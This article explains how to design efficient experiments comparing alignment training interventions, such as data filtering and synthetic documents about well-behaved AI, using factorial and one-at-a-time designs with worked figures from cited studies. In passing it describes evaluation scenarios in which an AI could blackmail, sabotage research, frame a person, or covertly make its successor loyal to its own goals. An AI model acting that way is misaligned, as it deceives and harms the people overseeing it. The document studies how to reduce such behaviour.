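# Designing efficient experiments to compare alignment training interventions under compute limits

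## What is being compared, and why training runs are scarce

Alignment training is the part of a language model's development meant to make the model behave as its developers intend, for instance by answering honestly or by leaving its human overseers in control. Much of this work involves changing the training data. Researchers add documents, remove others, or rewrite the answers that the model learns to imitate. Any deliberate change of this kind that researchers can include or leave out is an intervention. To find out whether an intervention works, they train one model with it and one without, then compare how the two behave.

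Comparing interventions becomes difficult when a team has more ideas to test than training runs. A run is one complete training of a model under one setting of all the interventions. A team with five interventions and money for ten runs has to choose which ten models to train, and that choice limits what the team can learn. Statisticians developed most of the available methods for agriculture and industry, where a single trial can also be slow and expensive.

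### The stages of training and the interventions in them

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the usual sequence for six open models built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of web pages, code and other text, and acquires most of its knowledge. Midtraining continues this training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. The boundary between the two is loose, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition. For the largest K2 model, pretraining covered 15.1 trillion tokens and midtraining about 1.9 trillion.

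Post-training follows and usually has two parts. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations, typically conversations containing the answers it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Researchers have tried alignment interventions at each of these stages. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Another model had written the reflections from a constitution of values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) midtrained models on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules, then tested whether the models followed the charter themselves. For supervised fine-tuning, Anthropic's *Teaching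 Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) used 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user brings an ethical dilemma and the model gives considered advice. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) mixed a small share of scenarios that reward honesty, openness to correction and similar traits into ordinary reinforcement learning data. Its comparison model started from the same point and received the same amount of compute.

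Some interventions can be combined in the same model, while others exclude each other. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered text about AI out of some models' training data, and for some models they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. A team can do either, both, or neither, so these are separate choices. They also varied when the synthetic documents entered: throughout training, only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage afterwards. They treated these timings as alternatives, so each model that got the documents had only one. Kutasov and colleagues similarly presented the same content either as documents or as chat.

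Whether the options are switches or alternatives changes how many models there are to consider. Three switches give eight possible settings, whereas three alternatives plus "none of them" give four. Researchers can sometimes choose which way to treat the options. Minder and colleagues treated timing as two switches (reflections from the start of pretraining and reflections in midtraining) and trained all four versions. The model with both switches on was trained on every reflection twice.

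### The outcome and its error

To compare models, researchers need a score for each one. Tice and colleagues used 4,174 short scenarios that each offer an AI one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, covertly, to the AI's own. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks the misaligned action. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of three "honeypot" tests, which are staged situations in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. On both measures, a lower score is better.

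Any such number has several sources of error. One is the limited number of scenarios. If a model would pick the harmful action in a proportion *p* of all scenarios of some type, and the test contains *n* independent ones, the standard error of the measured share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At *p* = 0.4, this is about 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 scenarios and 0.8 for 4,174. Another source is question format. Tice and colleagues put every question in eight formats, which differed in phrasing and in the order of the two options, and the standard error across formats was about 2 points for their baseline model. If a model's answers are sampled randomly, that adds a little more error.

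Training is also random. A number called the seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A replicate is another run of the same configuration (the same on/off setting of every intervention) with a new seed, and it yields a somewhat different model with a somewhat different score.

A longer test does little to reduce the variation between training runs. Random draws made separately for each question are independent and average out over many questions, but a training seed affects the answers to many questions together (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025). In one project on reasoning in a low-resource language, the sampling error on a 1,000-question benchmark was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026). That ratio may not hold for other setups,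 and measuring it requires training replicate runs, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) lists among the measurements that are too expensive for large models. Tice and colleagues could not afford extra seeds, so their error bars cover variation in the wording of the questions but not variation between runs.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a team has two interventions: adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, and filtering out stories about hostile ones. It trains four models and records the share of scenarios in which each picks the harmful action. The numbers in this example are invented.

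| | No filtering | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| **No added documents** | 40% | 30% |
| **Added documents** | 20% | 18% |

The documents lower the rate by 20 points without filtering (from 40 to 20) and by 12 points with it (from 30 to 18). The main effect of an intervention is its average effect over the settings of the others, so the main effect of the documents is −16 points. It also equals the average of the lower row (19) minus the average of the upper row (35). The average of one half of the runs minus the average of the other half is called a contrast. For filtering, the contrast between the columns is 24 − 30, or −6 points.

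An interaction is how much the effect of one intervention depends on whether another is on. Here filtering weakens the effect of the documents by 8 points. Statisticians usually quote half of that, 4 points, because the halved figure is again a contrast, the average of the two cells on one diagonal (40 and 18) minus the average of the other two (30 and 20). With no interaction, the two separate effects would add up, and the model with both interventions would score 40 − 20 − 10 = 10 percent. It actually scores 18 percent, so someone who had trained only the first three models and assumed no interaction would have been wrong by 8 points.

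Estimating an interaction well can take many runs. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a small model to label user requests as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the training examples also contained a written reason for the label. Including the reason raised accuracy by 4.0 points with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest, but by only 1.3 points when they updated all the weights. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 2.7 points. Its 95 percent interval, from 0.9 to 4.6, is wide even though the estimate uses 48 runs, between nine and fifteen for each of the four configurations.

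Each added on/off intervention doubles the number of configurations, because every existing configuration can be run with or without it. *k* interventions therefore give 2^*k* configurations, so three give 8 and ten give 1,024. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* (Rocke, 2025) lists 32 runs for five interventions, or 64 if the experimenter runs each configuration twice.

### What a run costs

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. Training one from scratch, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU hours, or about $35,000 at the $1.75 per GPU hour they assume. Training all 32 configurations of five interventions would therefore cost $1.12 million, and replicating each one would double that. On a cluster of 256 GPUs, the size they used for pretraining, each run would also take a little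 over three days, so 32 runs in a row would take about three and a half months. Larger developers face the same problem at a higher price. Because pretraining takes most of the computation, the K2 Team settled its main pretraining decisions in advance with small-scale experiments.

At the other extreme, a small fine-tune costs almost nothing. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 270 question-and-answer pairs took about 42 seconds on one GPU and cost roughly two cents. One model from the Tice experiment costs as much as a million and a half of these runs. Between the extremes, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop fixes for failures such as deception and sycophancy in small open models, with about 30 minutes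 of training on one GPU per attempt. When a run takes half a GPU hour, a team with five interventions can train every combination several times and has little need for a clever design.

Runs that use little compute often cannot replace larger ones. A fine-tune starts from a finished model, so it cannot test a change to that model's pretraining data. Small models may also respond differently from large ones. Minder and colleagues compared adding reflections from the start of pretraining with adding them only in midtraining, measuring how often each model chose a risky option in moral dilemmas. Starting early was better by about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. A team that had tested only the smaller model might have dropped the idea. Baines and colleagues found that their midtraining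 documents did not change the behavior of a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried, although the same approach steered larger models.

Sharing checkpoints between runs saves some compute. When Tice and colleagues added documents in midtraining only, they started from the pretrained checkpoint of their baseline model, so each new version needed 50 billion tokens of further base training instead of 550 billion. The compute a run needs thus depends on the earliest stage that the intervention changes. Interventions in fine-tuning can share everything up to the end of midtraining, while a filter on the pretraining data requires training from scratch.

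### Three questions and five ways to spend the runs

A team may want to know what each intervention does alone. In the invented table, the documents alone remove 20 points and filtering alone removes 10. Measuring both effects takes three runs, one for the baseline and one for each intervention.

A team may instead want to know what an intervention adds to the others, which matters most to a developer who already has a working recipe. The team then compares the full set of interventions with the same set minus that one. Filtering removes only 2 points when added to the documents, so a team that tested filtering alone would overestimate what it adds fivefold. Kutasov and colleagues tested the steps that produced their advice conversations in this way, leaving out one at a time. When they left out the last step, in which a model rewrites each answer to fit the constitution, the misalignment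 rate rose to 19 percent.

A team can make a good choice about which interventions to adopt without accurately estimating every effect. In the table, the model with both interventions has the lowest rate, 18 percent, but that is only 2 points below the model with documents alone. If replicates of a configuration vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. Filtering also removes text that might be useful for other purposes, so a team might reasonably adopt the documents without the filter.

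Choosing the method with the best score also introduces bias, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably due in part to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about their best method, which had the top score among roughly 150. Running the winning configuration again with a new seed gives a fairer estimate, but it uses more compute.

There are five main ways to spend a limited number of runs on these questions. The simplest is to change one intervention at a time, starting from either a baseline with everything off or a full recipe with everything on. A full factorial design tests every combination of *k* interventions, so it needs 2^*k* runs, but it allows the team to estimate every interaction. A fractional factorial design tests only a balanced subset of the combinations, which saves runs but leaves some effects aliased, meaning they can't be separated using the data. In an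 adaptive design, the team trains a few models first and uses the results to decide which to train next. Finally, a team can sometimes put several interventions into a single run and measure each one separately, which addresses several questions with one model.

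## The case for changing one intervention at a time

A team using this method trains a reference model, changes one intervention, trains again and compares the two models. Edward John Russell, who ran the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, recommended the method in 1926 with the rule that "only one question should be asked at a time". Statisticians later turned against it. Frey (2008), in *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, quotes both Russell and a 1994 textbook that celebrates the method's "final demise".

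Defenders of changing one intervention at a time first point to its practical advantages. Two models that differ in one respect are easy to compare. If adding documents lowers the misalignment rate from 40 to 20 percent, the documents are the obvious explanation, provided that the gap is large compared with the noise between runs. If a run crashes or someone finds a bug in one dataset, the team loses only the comparison that used that run, unless the failed run was the reference model. In a balanced design, every run contributes to every estimate, so losing one run damages them all. A team changing one intervention at a time can also stop early, because after four runs, including the reference, it has three finished comparisons.

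Industrial experiments often end early. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lec 18* (2008), Frey, a mechanical engineer, describes a maker of farm machinery that had planned about 30 experiments for a new tractor. When Frey's group asked for the reports, the company could produce only 5. Sometimes test equipment had broken down and the engineers had to go ahead with partial data. One team had found a good enough solution in its third experiment and canceled the rest.

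### Adding, removing and keeping what helps

The simplest one-at-a-time design adds each intervention alone to a baseline with none of them. This takes *k* + 1 runs for *k* interventions, or 6 runs for five interventions instead of the 32 needed to test every combination. All the comparisons share the baseline, so if it scores 2 points too low by chance, every intervention looks 2 points better than it is. Extra runs are therefore most useful on the baseline. For a fixed total number of runs, the comparisons are most precise with about √*k* times as many baseline runs as runs of each intervention, or twice as many for four interventions.

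The removal form, which machine learning researchers call an ablation, compares the full recipe with versions that each lack one intervention. It also takes *k* + 1 runs.

In the adaptive form, the starting point moves. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (2003), give the rules. The experimenter measures a starting configuration, then changes each factor in turn, keeping the change if the result beats the best so far and reversing it otherwise. They illustrate this with seven invented on/off factors, A to G, and a score that should be high:

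| Run | Factor tried | Score | Best score before | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6.5 | – | starting point |
| 2 | A | 7.5 | 6.5 | keep |
| 3 | B | 6.7 | 7.5 | reverse |
| 4 | C | 6.9 | 7.5 | reverse |
| 5 | D | 10.1 | 7.5 | keep |
| 6 | E | 9.8 | 10.1 | reverse |
| 7 | F | 10.0 | 10.1 | reverse |
| 8 | G | 9.9 | 10.1 | reverse |

Run 4 scores higher than run 3 but lower than run 2, so the experimenter returns C to its old setting. The experimenter finishes with A and D changed, after eight of 128 possible runs. The rule doesn't account for noise, and the 0.1-point difference that led the experimenter to reject F could easily be chance.

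Adaptive runs must happen one after another because each depends on the last decision, whereas the models in the other two forms can train at the same time. The delay matters less when results come quickly. In *Fractional Replication in Industrial Research*, the statistician Cuthbert Daniel named speed as the striking difference between industrial and agricultural experiments. Language model training can be fast or slow, from small fine-tunes to full pretraining runs.

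### Two studies of alignment training

Kutasov and colleagues tested the pipeline that wrote their "difficult advice" conversations by removing one step at a time. In the full pipeline, Anthropic's model Claude drafts a user's request, revises the draft and answers it under an instruction to follow the constitution. The answers are then rewritten. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the output of the full pipeline and on the output of versions with one step missing. The table gives the misalignment rates on the honeypot tests.

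| | Answers rewritten | Answers not rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts revised** | about 1% | 19% |
| **Prompts not revised** | 2% | not reported |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 22 percent before any of this training. Rewriting the answers therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the conversations helped little without it. The difference between 1 and 2 percent was within the error bars, so revising the prompts may add nothing once the answers have been rewritten.

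These results provide little evidence about the effect of prompt revision on its own, because none of the three runs left out both steps. If the two steps do not interact, a model trained without either would score about 20 percent (19 + 2 − 1). If it scored 30 percent, revising the prompts would be worth 11 points to a team that does not rewrite its answers. A team that lacks the resources to rewrite answers, and hopes better prompts will partly make up for it, would need a fourth run to measure this effect, but a team that plans to rewrite them anyway would not.

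The same gap appears on a larger scale when researchers compare many methods separately. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways to train a model on useful but risky data without spoiling its behavior elsewhere. In one setting, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on harmful medical advice, a kind of training that also makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They wanted the model to learn the medical behavior (a stand-in for a narrow skill) but stay aligned otherwise. They allowed about 300 examples of good behavior for each method.

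Simply mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but hurt performance on the medical task. Two other methods gave the best trade-off. The first, a KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting from its original predictions on the good examples. The second, direct preference optimization, trains the model to prefer an aligned answer over a misaligned one.

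The second setting used a smaller model, Gemma-2b-it, and arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model got better at arithmetic but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each training update that lies along the direction set by the alignment examples, worked best here. This ranking is less certain because the 95 percent intervals were wide even with six seeds.

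No reported model combined two of the seven methods, so the study shows which single method to try first but not whether a pair would do better. The KL penalty may overlap with the method that keeps the model's internal representations close to the original on the same examples. Safe LoRA performed poorly alone, but it changes the weights after training, so researchers could apply it on top of most of the others. Testing every combination of the seven methods would take 128 configurations, and more if the strength of each method also varied, so separate tests were a reasonable start.

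### When adding and removing disagree

The choice between adding and removing matters most when two interventions do the same job, or when each needs the other. These misalignment rates are invented:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B do the same job** | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **A and B work only together** | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

In the first row, adding either intervention to the baseline lowers the rate by 20 points, so both look valuable. Removing either one from the full recipe changes nothing, so both look useless, but a team that dropped both because of this ablation would return to 40 percent. In the second row, adding either intervention to the baseline has no effect, but removing either one from the full recipe raises the rate by 20 points, so each appears responsible for the full improvement.

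Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rejected both forms for this reason when they tested four add-ons to a coding agent in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*. They argue that neither form would reveal two add-ons that help only in combination. This is too strong for the removal form, which would show that the full set needs both add-ons, though not whether each also works alone.

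Let *M* be the main effect of an intervention and *I* its halved interaction with one other. Adding the intervention to the baseline measures *M* − *I*, and removing it from the full recipe measures *M* + *I*, so the two estimates differ by 2*I*. In the earlier example of documents and filtering, *M* was −16 points for the documents and *I* was 4, which gives the −20 and −12 in that table. With more interventions, *I* becomes the sum of the halved interactions with all the others (ignoring interactions among three or more), so small interactions can add up. If an intervention has a halved interaction of 2 points with each of four others, all in the same direction, the two estimates differ by 16 points.

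Daniel acknowledged this bias in "One-at-a-Time Plans" (1973) and showed how a few extra runs can remove it. In *Combining Adaptive and Designed Statistical Experimentation*, Foster (2009) describes one of Daniel's plans as suited to a laboratory with two setups working in parallel. One setup compares the baseline with the baseline plus A, and the other compares the full recipe with the full recipe minus A. The average of the two differences is *M*, and half the gap between them is the summed interaction. Doing this for five interventions takes 12 runs instead of 6, still far fewer than 32. The extra runs show whether an intervention's effect depends on the others, but not on which ones.

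### How large the effects must be

Even without interactions, each comparison uses the difference between two single runs, so a balanced design with the same number of runs would be more precise. Daniel's rule of thumb was to accept this lower precision when the expected effects are at least three or four times the average random error of a run. If replicates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the effects should be at least 6 to 8 points. In the invented example, the documents remove 20 points from the baseline, well above this threshold, but filtering removes only 2 points once the documents have been added, too few to meet it.

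Frey's group suspected that the adaptive form could tolerate more noise. They first asked how often experiments would have to be canceled before it beat a balanced design. In the cases they tried, it beat the balanced design even when they set the chance of cancellation to zero, so they suspected a mistake.

Frey and colleagues then ran a larger test using 27 published full factorial experiments from engineering, with 66 measured outcomes in total. They compared the adaptive form with a fractional factorial of resolution III, the smallest balanced fraction, in which main effects are aliased with interactions between pairs of factors. Both methods had the same number of runs. Since each published experiment had tried every combination, they could look up what either method would have found, add random noise and repeat the process 1,000 times.

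They measured success on a scale where 0 is the average of all configurations and 100 is the best one. Each cell below gives the adaptive form's score, then the fractional factorial's. Interaction strength is the share of the variation between configurations that main effects do not explain. Noise is the standard deviation of the added error divided by the standard deviation between configurations.

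| Interaction strength | No noise | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild (below 0.1)** | 100 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
| **Moderate (0.1 to 0.25)** | 96 / 90 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| **Strong (0.25 to 0.5)** | 86 / 67 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| **Dominant (above 0.5)** | 80 / 39 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

Frey and colleagues concluded that the adaptive form tends to do better if noise is below about a quarter of the factor effects, or if interactions make up more than a quarter of them. The fractional factorial does better when interactions are weak and runs are noisy. The example of documents and filtering is close to the boundary. Its interaction strength is 0.05, and a standard deviation of 2 points between replicates gives a noise level of 0.23. For mild interactions, the adaptive form did at least as well as the fractional factorial in 63 percent of cases at a noise level of 0.2,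 but in only 42 percent at 0.3.

One of the 27 experiments, on a process that sprays alumina coatings, shows how the fractional factorial can do worse. The engineers wanted low porosity. Averaged over the other settings, two detonations per second gave less porosity than four (4.7 against 6.3 percent), so an engineer going by main effects would choose two. But at the best settings of the other three factors, four per second gave 1.02 percent and two gave 2.13 percent. Without noise, the fractional factorial never found the 1.02 percent configuration and achieved about 75 percent of the possible improvement. The adaptive form found it in some orderings of the factors and achieved about 90 percent on average. This advantage disappeared at a noise level of about 0.6.

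### Gaining from interactions without estimating them

The adaptive form cannot separate an interaction from a main effect, but its defenders reply that it often benefits from interactions anyway. The 2 points that filtering removes once the documents have been added already include the interaction, and the team needs that figure to decide whether to add the filter. If two interventions do the same job, a team using the adaptive form keeps the first, measures no gain from the second and leaves it out.

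Frey gives a model of how often this works. Each of *n* factors takes the value −1 or +1, and the outcome is a sum of main effects, interactions between pairs and noise, whose sizes are random with standard deviations σ<sub>M</sub>, σ<sub>I</sub> and σ<sub>ε</sub>. After the experimenter has set the first two factors, the probability that their interaction works in the experimenter's favor is

½ + (1/π) arctan[ σ<sub>I</sub> / √(σ<sub>M</sub>² + (*n* − 2)σ<sub>I</sub>² + σ<sub>ε</sub>²/2) ].

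This is always above one half, though often only slightly. With seven factors, interactions a quarter the size of main effects and σ<sub>ε</sub> equal to σ<sub>M</sub>, it is about 56 percent. It can reach about 80 percent if the interaction is the largest in the system. These small advantages add up over the sequence, and Frey finds that eight runs on seven factors typically achieve around 80 percent of the possible improvement.

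The requirement under the same model is looser than Daniel's. When interactions are about a quarter the size of main effects, which Frey considers typical in engineering, the adaptive form beats a resolution III design as long as σ<sub>ε</sub> is smaller than σ<sub>M</sub>. Switching a factor from −1 to +1 changes the outcome by twice its coefficient, so this condition holds when main effects are at least about twice the noise. Foster gives the threshold from the 2003 study as 1.5 times the noise, compared with Daniel's 4, and notes that the two estimates are based on different data.

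The starting point matters more than the order in which the experimenter tries the factors. In a case study of sheet metal spinning on MIT OpenCourseWare, Frey compared random starting points with informed ones, where engineers had a 75 percent chance of guessing the better setting of each factor. With informed starts, the adaptive form beat the balanced design at every noise level. The invented pair that works only together shows why. From the baseline, neither A nor B alone brings a gain, so the adaptive form stops at 40 percent. From the full recipe, removing either one makes the result worse, so it keeps both. A team that already has a working recipe may therefore do better by starting there and testing removals.

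These results may not carry over to model training, since the 27 experiments had at most six factors each and none involved a language model. Frey and colleagues also treated the published measurements as the true values, so any noise counted as interaction. They acknowledge that this may exaggerate interaction strength, which would favor the adaptive form because its advantage was largest where interactions seemed strongest. The method is also more useful to a team that wants a better model than to one that wants to know why the model improved.

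Some industry engineers objected that the comparison was too easy, because they seldom use resolution III designs and consider the aliasing too risky. Frey's group responded by extending the method to larger budgets. *Adaptive One Factor at a Time Experiments* (Frey, 2008) describes running several adaptive sequences from different starting points and choosing each setting by a weighted vote. With seven interventions, four such sequences would take 32 runs.

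## The case for running every combination

In 1926, Russell recommended asking one question at a time. Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the same station, called this advice "wholly mistaken" in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) and proposed putting "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire" to nature instead. He meant a full factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the treatments.

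Fisher expected factorial experiments to measure single effects more precisely and to show how the treatments interact. But according to a historical review by Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, Fisher thought a third advantage mattered most: a conclusion drawn under varied conditions has a wider basis than one drawn with everything else held constant.

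Frank Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, illustrated this with a country that has just begun to grow a new crop. One experimenter looks for the best variety while another tests fertilizers, and the second has to pick some variety to test them on. Three years later, the first announces that a different variety is better. The fertilizer results may still hold for that variety, but nobody has checked. The variety trials have the same weakness because they all used one standard dose of fertilizer. Two alignment teams can have the same problem if one tests filters without added documents, the other tests added documents without filters, and their employer then wants to use both.

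Yates also had a real case, a trial of nitrogen and potash on peas. These are the total yields in pounds, each from six plots:

| | No nitrogen | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| **No potash** | 317.3 | 365.1 |
| **Potash** | 307.5 | 327.1 |

Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds to the yield without potash but only 19.6 with it. If these yields are about right, someone who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash, and potash only on plots with nitrogen, would correctly drop potash but wrongly conclude that nitrogen hardly matters. But the interaction was not statistically significant, and unless it recurred in other trials, Yates preferred to rely on the main effects, which were +33.7 pounds for nitrogen and −23.9 for potash.

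Two years later, Yates's *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (1937) was written for experimenters who already accepted the advantages of such trials but had trouble laying them out and analyzing them. Yates wrote that those who still tested single factors and guessed at the rest were "merely emulating the tactics of an ostrich".

### Why every run counts toward every effect

Suppose a team trains *N* models, divided equally among all the combinations. The main effect of any intervention is the average score of the *N*/2 runs that have it minus the average of the *N*/2 runs that don't. If scores vary independently between replicates with variance σ², each average has variance 2σ²/*N*, and the difference between them has variance

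4σ²/*N*.

The number of interventions does not appear in this formula, so sixteen runs measure a main effect equally well whether the team crosses two interventions and trains each combination four times or crosses four interventions and trains each combination once.

Three interventions, A, B and C, give eight combinations. In the table below, a plus sign under A, B or C means the intervention is on. The team finds the signs for an interaction by multiplying the signs of the interventions involved.

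| Run | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| A | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| B | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| A, B | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| C | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| A, C | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| B, C | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| A, B, C | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Each column gives one contrast, which is the mean score of the four runs marked plus minus the mean score of the four marked minus. Two of the four runs with A also have B, and two have C, as do two of the four runs without A. The main effects of B and C therefore cancel when the team calculates the effect of A. The eight scores yield seven separate contrasts, each with variance σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of replicates. If σ is 2 points, the standard error of each contrast is about 1.4 points.

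Changing one intervention at a time takes only four runs for three interventions, but each comparison has variance 2σ², or a standard error of 2.8 points. To reduce the standard error to 1.4 points, the team would have to train each of its four models four times, for 16 runs in total. Fifteen runs are enough if it trains the baseline six times and each intervention three times. For five interventions, a full factorial takes 32 runs, and one-at-a-time testing needs 96 to match its precision, or about 84 with extra baseline runs.

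This comparison applies when the team wants main effects, not the effect of each intervention alone. Only two of the eight factorial runs directly measure the effect of A alone, so the estimate has variance 2σ², the same as one-at-a-time testing achieves with four runs. If the team wants only the effects of A, B and C alone, and isn't willing to assume that the effects add up, the full factorial takes twice as many runs and is no more precise.

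Walwyn and colleagues give an example from a trial in which 1,310 smokers received different combinations of three kinds of text message. The standard error of the main-effect coefficients was 0.058 (on a logarithmic scale) whether they analyzed two kinds or all three. But the standard error for the effect of sending one kind without the others rose from 0.163 to 0.232 when they added the third kind to the analysis.

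### Filtering and adding documents

Tice and colleagues crossed two of their interventions in this way. The first was a filter that removed documents mentioning AI companies, language models or fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and documents that combined words like "robot" with words like "kills". It removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents and 7.9 percent of the midtraining documents. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount.

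The second intervention was the set of documents about well-behaved AI systems. Other language models wrote them to match 2,671 of the test scenarios, with about 2,800 documents per scenario. In each document, an AI chooses the aligned action, often after considering the misaligned one. The documents made up about 1 percent of the text when the team added them throughout training.

There are eight models, because the filter is either on or off and the documents are either absent or added at one of the three timings. All eight had the same post-training. "Continued pretraining" is the short extra stage after midtraining. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action in the 2,671 scenarios when the prompt contained only instructions for answering.

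| Documents | No filter | Filter | Change due to filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 34.9% | 30.8% | −4.1 |
| **Throughout training** | 13.2% | 15.6% | +2.4 |
| **Midtraining only** | 24.2% | 20.4% | −3.8 |
| **Continued pretraining only** | 15.2% | 11.9% | −3.3 |

The first two rows form a two-by-two design. The main effect of the documents is the average of the second row minus the average of the first, 14.4 − 32.85, or −18.45 points. For the filter, it is 23.2 − 24.05, or −0.85 points. The filter removes 4.1 points without the documents and adds 2.4 with them, a difference of 6.5, so the halved interaction is 3.25. Pairing the first row with each of the other two gives the rest of this table:

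| Documents added | Main effect of documents | Main effect of filter | Halved interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Throughout training** | −18.45 | −0.85 | +3.25 |
| **Midtraining only** | −10.55 | −3.95 | +0.15 |
| **Continued pretraining only** | −19.30 | −3.70 | +0.40 |

The filter may be counterproductive when the documents are present throughout training. This is plausible, since Tice and colleagues cite earlier research in which some toxic text in pretraining helped models learn what to avoid. A model that has never read about badly behaved AI may learn less from stories in which an AI resists temptation. Alternatively, the filter may lower the score by about 4 points in every case, and one of the two models with documents throughout training may have scored unusually well or badly by chance. If the effects simply added up, the model with both the filter and the documents would have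 scored 9.1 percent instead of 15.6.

One run per configuration can't settle whether the interaction is real. With four runs, the formula 4σ²/*N* gives a variance of σ², so the standard error of the interaction equals the standard deviation between replicates. If that standard deviation is 1 point, an interaction of 3.25 points is hard to explain by chance. If it is 2 points, the interaction is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Tice and colleagues trained no replicates, so nobody knows which figure is closer. If the standard deviation is 2 points, reducing the standard error to 1 point would take four runs of each configuration. Those 16 runs would cost about $560,000 if each starts from scratch.

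Asking the same models more questions does little to rule out luck in their training. On 1,503 further scenarios with no matching documents, the filter again made the model with documents throughout training worse, from 9.6 to 12.8 percent, but any such luck would have affected this result too.

Changing the prompt shows how fragile the pattern is. Tice and colleagues also tested the models with three short descriptions of their role. This table gives the change in the misalignment rate due to the filter, in percentage points:

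| Prompt | No documents | Documents throughout | Midtraining only | Continued pretraining only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions only** | −4.1 | +2.4 | −3.8 | −3.3 |
| **"AI assistant"** | −9.6 | −1.8 | −2.7 | +0.1 |
| **"Helpful"** | −7.8 | −3.3 | −4.0 | +0.8 |
| **"Helpful, honest, and harmless"** | −5.8 | −2.0 | −1.2 | +3.0 |

With instructions only, the filter appears to backfire when the documents are added throughout training. With the longest role description, it appears to backfire only when they are added at the very end. An explanation that fits the first row would be hard to apply to the last. By contrast, the documents lowered the rate by 10 to 29 points in all 24 comparisons, whatever the prompt, timing or filter. Tice and colleagues concluded that adding filtering to the documents helps too little to justify its complexity and the risk of losing useful text. That is reasonable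 under either reading, because the filter never lowers the rate by more than 4 points once the documents are included.

Larger factorial designs can provide a rough estimate of the noise even without replicates. Yates described a sugar beet trial that tested three fertilizers at three doses each, with one plot for each of the 27 combinations. Yates expected most of the interactions to be negligible and used their apparent size to estimate random error. With five on/off interventions in 32 runs, 16 of the 31 contrasts are interactions among three or more interventions, and a team could use them in the same way. If some of these interactions are real, the estimate will be too high. A two-by-two design has only three contrasts, and all of them are needed to estimate the two main effects and their interaction.

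### Interactions depend on the scale

Whether two interventions interact also depends on how the team measures the outcome. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the rates were as follows:

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| **No documents** | 33.5% | 27.7% |
| **Documents throughout** | 9.3% | 7.3% |

The filter lowers the misalignment rate by 5.8 percentage points without the documents and by 2.0 with them, so in percentage points the effects of the two interventions overlap. But the model with only the documents picks the misaligned action just 9.3 percent of the time, so it has less room to improve. A common way to allow for this is to use the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the misalignment rate. The filter multiplies the odds by 0.76 without the documents and by 0.77 with them. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, these changes are −0.27 and −0.26, so there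 is almost no interaction. Adding the separate effects in percentage points predicts a rate of 3.5 percent for the model with both interventions. Adding them in log-odds predicts 7.2 percent, close to the actual rate of 7.3 percent.

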